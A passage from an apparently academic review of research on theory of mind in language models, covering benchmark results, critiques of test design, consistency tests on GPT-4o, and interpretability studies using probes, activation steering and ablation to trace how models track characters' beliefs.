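On ToMi's questions about beliefs, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 60% and GPT-4 scored 59%. The appendix treats these scores as a sign that theory of mind had not emerged, but that conclusion was too firm. A few months later, Zhou and colleagues reported that GPT-4 scored 93% on ToMi questions, so the low score must have depended heavily on the choice of questions and prompts.

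Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison because their size and training are public. In the study of 41 models, Trott and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the number of parameters was associated with about 8 more points of accuracy. Instruction tuning had no clear effect. OLMo 2 13B had the best score, 74.5%, which matched GPT-3's score in 2022 but was below the 82.7% for people. It is less than half the size of the largest OLMo 2 model in the study.

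Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, studied when this ability appears during training. They ran the same passages on copies of the OLMo 2 models saved at successive stages of training, and on the older Pythia models, which had trained on about a tenth as much text. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance. The smallest OLMo 2 model improved little despite having trained on far more text than Pythia, and the two larger ones improved only late in pretraining. Improvement therefore required both a large enough model and enough training text.

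Later training helped OLMo 2 13B mainly on passages in which the character has a false belief and the last sentence doesn't mention thinking, as in "David goes to get the wine from the". These passages best test whether a model is following the character's belief, because there is no "thinks" to hint that the character is mistaken. Later training had no average effect across 41 models, but that average can hide a gain like this. Instruction tuning also greatly improved PaLM's answers about nested beliefs, though some of that gain may have come from handling the question format better.

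Later models with much higher scores were not just larger but had also trained on conversations and on people's reactions to their replies, which supply some of the feedback that the 2022 paper said books and articles lack. Their scores therefore don't refute the claim that size alone would not suffice, although models have learned more from static text than Sap and his co-authors expected.

### When a failure has another cause

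Wrong answers, like right ones, can mislead about whether a model has theory of mind. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers have to complicate tests to find failures in better models, and each complication adds demands that have little to do with understanding minds, such as remembering a longer story, tracking more people or working out what a material does. Developmental psychologists have met the same problem. When they simplified false-belief tasks, some younger children who had failed the usual versions showed signs of understanding false beliefs.

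Putting a test into words creates another difficulty, because readers assume that the details they are given matter. A child who watches a puppet find a bag sees the whole scene and decides what to attend to, while a reader gets only what someone chose to write down. If the story of the transparent bag adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is inside, a reader may take this as a hint that Sam has to rely on the label, even though the detail is obvious and changes nothing.

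Hu and colleagues find a similar hint in one of the altered stories used by Shapira and colleagues. A hard drive contains audio files but is "confusingly" labeled "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so the expected answer is that she believes the drive contains audio. The word "confusingly" leads the reader to expect that someone will be confused.

*ToMChallenges* (2023) questions whether some of the tests by Ullman and by Shapira and colleagues measure theory of mind at all. This criticism applies more to passing the tests than to failing them, because a model can pass some of them just by naming what is really there. A model that says Sam expects chocolate in a transparent bag of popcorn has still made some kind of mistake.

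Extra demands also can't explain every failure. Rivière and colleagues tested a change that gives the model nothing more to read or picture. In one passage, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. They replaced David's name with Marta's in the last sentence. Although Marta had moved the wine herself, OLMo 2 13B tended to favour the garage when the sentence began "Marta thinks", especially if David had missed the move. The model could usually identify who had moved an object, but not who had put it in its original place. It seems to have mixed up what the two characters knew, and keeping track of that is central to theory of mind. The paper gives no human scores for these questions, and the word "thinks" may have misled some people too.

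How much one such failure matters depends on what theory of mind is. Kosinski argues that a few failed tasks don't prove that a model can't pass others, just as a few white swans don't prove that there are no black ones. Nor do they show what proportion of tasks the model would fail. This is right if theory of mind is a skill that a model can have to a greater or lesser degree. If it is instead a single general method, like multiplication, Ullman is right that one failure on an easy case outweighs many successes.

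Keller and Eisenmann describe another defence, that theory of mind varies between cultures and individuals, so a language model might express it in its own way. This defence needs a limit, or no failure could count against a model. As a practical limit, Hu and colleagues suggest that researchers list the extra demands of each test and add controls for them. For the transparent bag, a control could ask whether someone standing in front of it can see the popcorn. If a model answers "yes" and still says that Sam believes the label, a failure to understand that the bag is see-through can't explain its error.

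The cause of a failure matters less to someone deciding whether to use a model where a mistake could hurt people. Hu and colleagues accept that the hardest tests are appropriate in such settings.

### Training on published failures

Suppose a program multiplies by looking up answers in a table, and its owner adds the correct answer each time the program gets a problem wrong. This raises its score without changing its method. Hu and colleagues call the equivalent in language models "training away", when a company trains a model on questions the model got wrong.

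New questions are the usual remedy for contamination, but they work only once against this practice, because testing the model gives the company the questions. The company may also change the model's training without changing its name, so people can mistake a later, better score for evidence of an ability the model had all along. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing open models that no one can alter between tests.

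Kosinski's partial answer is that exposure to similar stories is inevitable and even central to his argument, because children also seem to develop theory of mind by hearing about people who disagree or make mistakes. Training a model on its failures isn't cheating if it learns something general from them, as a child might from being corrected.

Researchers can check this by training a model on one situation and testing it on a different one that depends on the same principle. Hu and colleagues describe a benchmark, AGENT, that does this. A model may learn from scenes where someone crosses a bridge instead of walking around a pit, and then be tested on one where someone can go through a hole in a barrier or walk around it. In both cases, people prefer the easier route. By this standard, fine-tuning on ExploreToM's stories had mixed results, since it helped Llama with the similar ToMi stories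 but not with FANToM's conversations.

The question remains unsettled for closed models because outsiders can't see what the developers added. Researchers can inspect the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, but its best score on the 192 passages is still below people's, so there is little human-level success to explain.

### Does theory of mind have to be a theory?

Psychologists themselves disagree about how people read minds. Hu and colleagues outline three accounts. In the classic one, people have something like a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and they run it backwards to get from an action to its likely cause. Some researchers express this with Bayes' rule:

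P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

Suppose Ben walks into the kitchen, and an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that he wants coffee and a 70% chance that he is looking for his keys. Ben would pick up a mug 80% of the time if he wanted coffee and 10% of the time if he was looking for his keys. If he picks one up, the chance that he wants coffee rises to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.24/0.31, or about 77%.

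According to simulation accounts, the observer needs no such theory, because she can imagine being in Ben's place and use her own decision-making to work out what would lead her to pick up a mug. In the third account, people connect visible features directly with mental states, without working through how one causes the other. For example, an observer may have learned that people holding empty mugs tend to want a drink.

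All three accounts can explain a right answer to the Sally-Anne story. An observer with a theory reasons that people look for things where they last saw them. An observer who simulates ignores the move she has just watched and works out where she would look herself. An observer who relies on learned connections may associate leaving the room with looking in the old place. A correct answer from a child or a model therefore can't show which process produced it.

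The accounts also affect how strong an objection it is to say that a model "only" uses learned associations. If people also infer some mental states this way, the objection doesn't by itself distinguish models from people, and critics have to show that a model's associations fail in cases where people's work. Simulation is harder to apply to a language model, which has no experience of wanting things to draw on. Of the methods tested so far, the closest to simulation may be SimToM, which removes everything a character missed and has the model answer from what is left.

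Hu and colleagues distinguish three claims people make when they say a model has theory of mind: that it gives the same answers as people, that it uses the same process, and that this process is a theory which it runs backwards. Each claim includes the one before. The first can be accepted without settling how people understand other minds, which psychologists dispute. But if the third is required, people would lack theory of mind too if it turned out that they understand others by simulation.

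## Consistency tests and studies of what happens inside the model

If a model has a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to action, it should apply that theory consistently across stories. It should also be able to use the theory both to predict what someone will do and to explain what they did. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o does both. A model could pass with a stable theory quite unlike a person's, because they did not require what Hu and colleagues call computation matching.

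### Fruit containers and a film festival

In the fruit world, a character called Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason cannot see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o predicted which container he would open for each of the 243 combinations of his beliefs (9), his desires (3) and the actual contents (9).

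In the film world, the character is at a festival in a country whose language he doesn't speak. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and films last two hours, so he can see only one. Each is an action film, a romance or both. Every situation in the fruit world has a counterpart here, as in this pair:

| | Fruit world | Film world |
|---|---|---|
| Easy option | Box beside him | Film in 5 minutes |
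| Costly option | Basket 50 steps away | Film in 90 minutes |
| Likes | Apples | Action |
| Dislikes | Oranges | Romance |
| Believes the easy option is | Oranges | A romance |
| Believes the costly option is | Apples | An action film |
| Should choose | Basket | Film in 90 minutes |

Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of several simple programs. The most human-like program accounts for beliefs, desires and effort, and the others leave out one or more of these. GPT-4o's predictions matched those of the human-like program best in both worlds, but the match was weaker in the film world, where a program that leaves out beliefs came second.

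The human-like program chooses the basket only if Jason thinks the basket holds something he likes and the box doesn't. It chooses the box the other 85% of the time, so a model could agree with it well by always choosing the box. But GPT-4o agreed less well with a program that always chooses the box, so it must have picked the basket in some of the cases where the human-like program did.

The researchers then checked whether GPT-4o's answers in one world predicted its answers to the matching questions in the other. They also had it infer what the character believed or wanted from what he did. A model that applied one theory to both worlds should have correlations close to 1.

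| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between worlds |
|---|---|
| What he will do | .48 |
| What he believes | .78 |
| What he wants | .18 |
| What he believes and wants | .39 |

The two worlds are not quite equivalent, though. Jason can take an apple from a box of mixed fruit and leave the oranges, so he has no reason to walk past the box. Someone who dislikes romance can't remove it from an action romance, and might sensibly wait for a pure action film. An 85-minute wait may also seem worse than a 50-step walk. Even someone with a single theory might therefore answer some of the matching questions differently, and the study has no human scores to show how often people do. But the differences between the worlds seem too small to explain a correlation as low as .18.

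The third study compared GPT-4o's predictions with its explanations within each world. Suppose it predicts a 90% chance that Jason goes to the basket if he dislikes oranges and a 10% chance if he likes them. If he was initially as likely to dislike oranges as to like them, Bayes' rule gives a 90% chance that he dislikes them once he has gone to the basket. A model that answers 50% is not using its own predictions to explain what he did.

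GPT-4o's explanations were far from what its predictions implied. In the film world, the correlations were .03 for beliefs, .57 for desires and .13 for both together, according to an earlier version of the paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025).

The researchers also tried a more lenient check, in case GPT-4o had a consistent method that did not follow Bayes' rule. They gave it the belief, desire or both that it had inferred from an action and recorded whether it then predicted that action. In the film world, it did so 81.1% of the time for beliefs, 83.5% for desires and 88.9% for both together.

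The 2026 paper counts this as a failure because it expects a consistent model to score close to 100%, but that standard is too strict because some of the actions have no good explanation. If Jason likes both fruits, no belief about the containers gives him a reason to walk to the basket. One in six of the belief questions has this problem, so a predictor that followed the human-like rules perfectly would score 83% on them. The paper's conclusion that GPT-4o's predictions are "unrelated" to its inferences is therefore too strong, though the near-zero correlation for beliefs is still a poor result.

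All three studies used only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues expect similar results from other language models but did not test any. A reasoning model could check an explanation against its own prediction before answering, so it might well be more consistent.

### Reading a belief from a model's activations

Consistency tests infer a model's method from its answers. If the model's weights are public, researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer of the network. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from these numbers:

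p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are activations, and training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b. The result p is the estimated probability that the property holds. For example, if the activations are 0.8, −0.4 and 1.5, the weights are 1, 2 and 0.6, and b is −0.4, then z is 0.5 and p is about 62%. Real probes use many more activations.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2023. They used stories from BigToM, including the one in which a coworker replaces Noor's oat milk with almond milk. After each story they added a statement, which in Noor's case was about what is in the pitcher. One set of probes learned to predict whether the statement was true, and another learned to predict whether the main character believed it.

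| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | No | Yes |

The probes used the output of Mistral's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They could predict whether the statement was true from many of the heads. They could not predict Noor's belief from most heads, but they were right more than 80% of the time for a group in the middle layers.

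That result means Mistral must have already combined the two facts that Noor's belief depends on, whether she saw the swap and which milk the statement names. A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives the right answer in all four rows.

A model might not use a belief that a probe can read from its activations. Activations contain a lot of information that has no effect on the answer, and researchers can train a probe to find it anyway. To find out whether the model uses the belief, they have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

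Zhu and colleagues did this by pushing the activations of selected heads in a chosen direction while the model answered:

new activations = old activations + α × s × d

Here d is the direction, s is how much the activations normally vary along it, and α is the strength of the push. They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek 7B Chat, another small model. The table shows accuracy on questions about what the character believes. "Both" again means the model must answer both versions of a story correctly.

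| Direction of the push | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| "The character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| "The character believes it, but it is untrue" | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

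The probes in the third row could read the character's belief, but the direction taken from them had almost no effect on Mistral's answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a stronger signal about what is true overrode it. The direction in the last row, which separates the character's belief from the truth, doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs.

DeepSeek's results are less encouraging. It gained 27 points on false beliefs but lost 10 on true ones, and its score for getting both right barely changed. The intervention seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to assume that characters are mistaken, but not much better at telling when they are.

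Directions found with the belief questions also had some effect on answers to other questions about the same stories, raising Mistral's score for predicting the character's action in both versions from 26% to 33%. This suggests that models use some of the same activations for both kinds of question. It does not show how either model normally arrives at an answer, because a large enough change to the activations can produce behaviour that never occurs without intervention.

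### How Llama finds out what Carla believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole process from story to answer, mainly in Llama 3 70B Instruct, a Meta model from 2024. Their stories follow one template. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other is doing. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains.

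The account they propose has four steps. The layers in brackets are those in which they found evidence of each step.

1. The model numbers the characters, objects and drinks in order of appearance. Carla is character 2, the cup is object 2 and coffee is drink 2 (layers 20–34).
2. At the word "coffee", the model stores the numbers for Carla and the cup alongside the number for the drink. This binds the three together (layers 33–38).
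3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and their numbers pass to the last token of the prompt. There the model's attention finds the place in the story where the same two numbers are stored, and retrieves "drink 2", though not yet the word "coffee" (layers 34–52).
4. Attention then uses "drink 2" to find the word with that number, and retrieves "coffee" (layers 52–56).

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In a lookback, the model keeps one copy of a reference beside information it may need and another at the point where it needs that information. When the copies match, attention carries the information to that point.

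For evidence, the researchers ran the model on the first story and a second one, in which Carla and her cup come first and she fills the cup with tea. They copied the last token's activations from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. When they copied from layers after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 tests, because by then it had retrieved the word itself.

When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The four steps explain this answer, because Carla's drink comes first in the second story, so the copied activations contain "drink 1", and drink 1 in the original story is beer. A model that had simply associated Carla with a drink would not be expected to give that answer.

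If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob, she should also know what is in the bottle. The model then uses a third lookback. It stores a reference at the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens carry a copy of that reference. When the reference and the copy match, information about Bob passes to the question, and the model treats Carla as knowing what Bob knows.

Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying activations from a story in which one character can see the other into a story in which she cannot. Copying the activations for the sentence about seeing changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Copying those for the question instead changed the answer only after layer 31. In the layers between, copying either set alone did not work but copying both did, as expected if two references have to match. It is unclear exactly what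 the model retrieves about Bob, because the possibilities cannot be distinguished using a story with only two characters.

This is strong evidence that Llama has a general procedure for such stories and isn't recalling memorised answers. It is less clear how much of the procedure is theory of mind. The first four steps would work equally well for the question "What did Carla put in the cup?", and only the lookback for seeing concerns what one character knows about another's actions. Most of the questions also contrast knowledge with ignorance rather than with false belief, since a character who missed something holds no false belief about it. The researchers found the same mechanism in BigToM's stories, which do include false beliefs. But they analysed only questions that the model answered correctly, so the account doesn't explain its mistakes.

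In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for the point at which a model separates belief from fact. In their stories, Anna believes a red cup is blue, and the model completes a sentence about what Anna thinks or what is true. They studied open-weight Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

They found that one part of the activations holds the colour. Replacing it with the same part from a story about another colour changes the answer, about equally well whether the question is about Anna or the cup. A different part, at the end of the question, determines whether the model gives the believed colour or the real one. Transferring that part from another story switched the answer between blue and red every time and never produced the other story's colour. When they removed the belief version of this part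 from OLMo 2 7B, the model's accuracy about Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

The study also shows that a probe can read information that does not control the answer. At the colour word, a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct distinguished with perfect accuracy between words from the sentence about Anna's belief and words from the one about reality. But the part of the activations that controls the colour there works the same way for both, and the model selects between them later, at the question. A researcher using only the probe might have concluded that the model separates belief from reality at the colour word.

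### Parts that serve theory of mind and other tasks

Another approach is to damage part of a model and see which abilities get worse. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a small change to each parameter would worsen a model's answers to false-belief tasks. They picked the most sensitive parameters and dropped any that were also important for predicting ordinary text. They then replaced each one left in this set with the average value of the other parameters in its part of the network. They replaced as few as 0.001% of all parameters, or 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

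The table gives average scores on Kosinski's false-belief stories and their controls.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.9% | 47.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.9% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8% | 63.4% |

Replacing random parameters had no such effect. But Wu and colleagues tried parameter sets of many sizes in each model and reported the size that lowered the score most, which exaggerates the typical damage.

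Most of the damaged models also did worse on MMLU's exam questions and at repeating a passage word for word, so it would be wrong to call these parameters the model's theory of mind. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to rotary position embedding, the method most of these models use to represent where each token is in the text. Without reliable positions, a model has trouble locating information in any passage, and false-belief stories depend heavily on the order of events. In Jamba, which doesn't use this method, the researchers found no set of parameters whose replacement did much harm.

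The effect also differed between kinds of story, which the averages hide. After the damage, Llama 3 8B Instruct's score rose from 87.5% to 96% on the stories with false labels, but fell from 41% to 17% on the control in which the character looks inside the container, so that the usual plot doesn't apply.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) examined whether models use the same internal mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. People appear to use some of the same brain regions for both. Across 48 open-weight models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at .68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than tests of general language ability did.

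General ability could still explain these results, so the researchers also looked inside 20 of the models with a method from brain imaging. They compared each unit's activation on two kinds of story. In one kind, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them while he is out. In the other, a bus company changes its timetable but old printed copies remain. Both involve outdated information, but only the first involves a mind. The researchers then took the units that responded most differently, at most 1% of the total, and set them to zero. They did the same with other sets of stories, including some about economic games and moral blame.

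Averaged over all the models and sets of stories, this lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and by more than switching off an equal number of units that responded similarly to both kinds of story. That supports the idea of shared machinery. Three other results weaken it:

- The researchers could not show that the damage to pragmatics was greater than the damage to general language ability.
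- Units selected with stories about what speakers mean should have mattered most for pragmatics, but switching them off did no more harm than switching off the comparison units.
- In the models they checked, scores for entity tracking, which means keeping track of what is where, fell about as much as scores for theory of mind and pragmatics.

The last of these fits what Prakash and colleagues found in Llama, where most of the steps keep track of who did what to which object. It also fits the errors that GPT-4o and other models made on ExploreToM, many of which had nothing to do with differing beliefs. Models may handle beliefs largely with general mechanisms for tracking changing situations, plus a smaller part that tracks who knows what. People probably need both abilities for these stories too, so a model's use of general tracking doesn't show that it lacks theory of mind.

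### Beyond short stories and open models

Some of the findings hold across several models. Prakash and colleagues found similar lookbacks in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and Steele and colleagues found the same division of labour in three model families. *Mechanist* (2026) identifies attention heads in two small Pythia models that matter for keeping a person's stated belief apart from the facts, and reproduces the result in OLMo. During Pythia 1B's pretraining, this ability changed in step with the growing effect of switching the heads off. But Pythia models still perform at chance on the moved-object stories that Rivière and colleagues used, so separating a stated belief from the facts is not enough to work out a belief from what someone saw.

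According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Bortoletto and others found that probes read characters' beliefs more reliably in larger and instruction-tuned models. Varying the prompt made those beliefs harder to read, even when the changes should have made no difference, while what is true in the story stayed easy to read. Models' activations therefore show a fragility similar to the one Ullman and others found in models' answers. Steele and colleagues describe it as a limitation that their stories use just three templates and a handful of colours.

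*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question can involve a chain of four people's beliefs without requiring anyone to tell their beliefs apart. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone move a cake and see one another watching, then Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is where they saw it go. The paper therefore counts the distinct events needed to settle what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on down the chain. By this count, only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions need four events.

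Researchers wrote new stories in which the number of events needed to answer each question equals the number of minds it involves. The models answered without being prompted to reason first.

| Model | One mind | Two minds | Three minds | Four minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% |
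| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% |

People also struggled with these questions. In a small trial, they answered a third correctly overall, and about 9% of the questions involving four or five minds, though they could not reread the stories while answering. Low scores on these questions are therefore not evidence that models reason differently from people.

You and colleagues also altered activations in two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B. When these models got a nested question wrong, they had often retrieved the event that determines the answer to a shorter question. For example, they retrieved the event for what Amy thinks Ben thinks when the question was what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks. Outside researchers cannot run the same experiment on GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 because they do not have access to those models' activations. These closed models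 get many of the same questions wrong, but researchers cannot tell from the answers alone whether the reason is the same.
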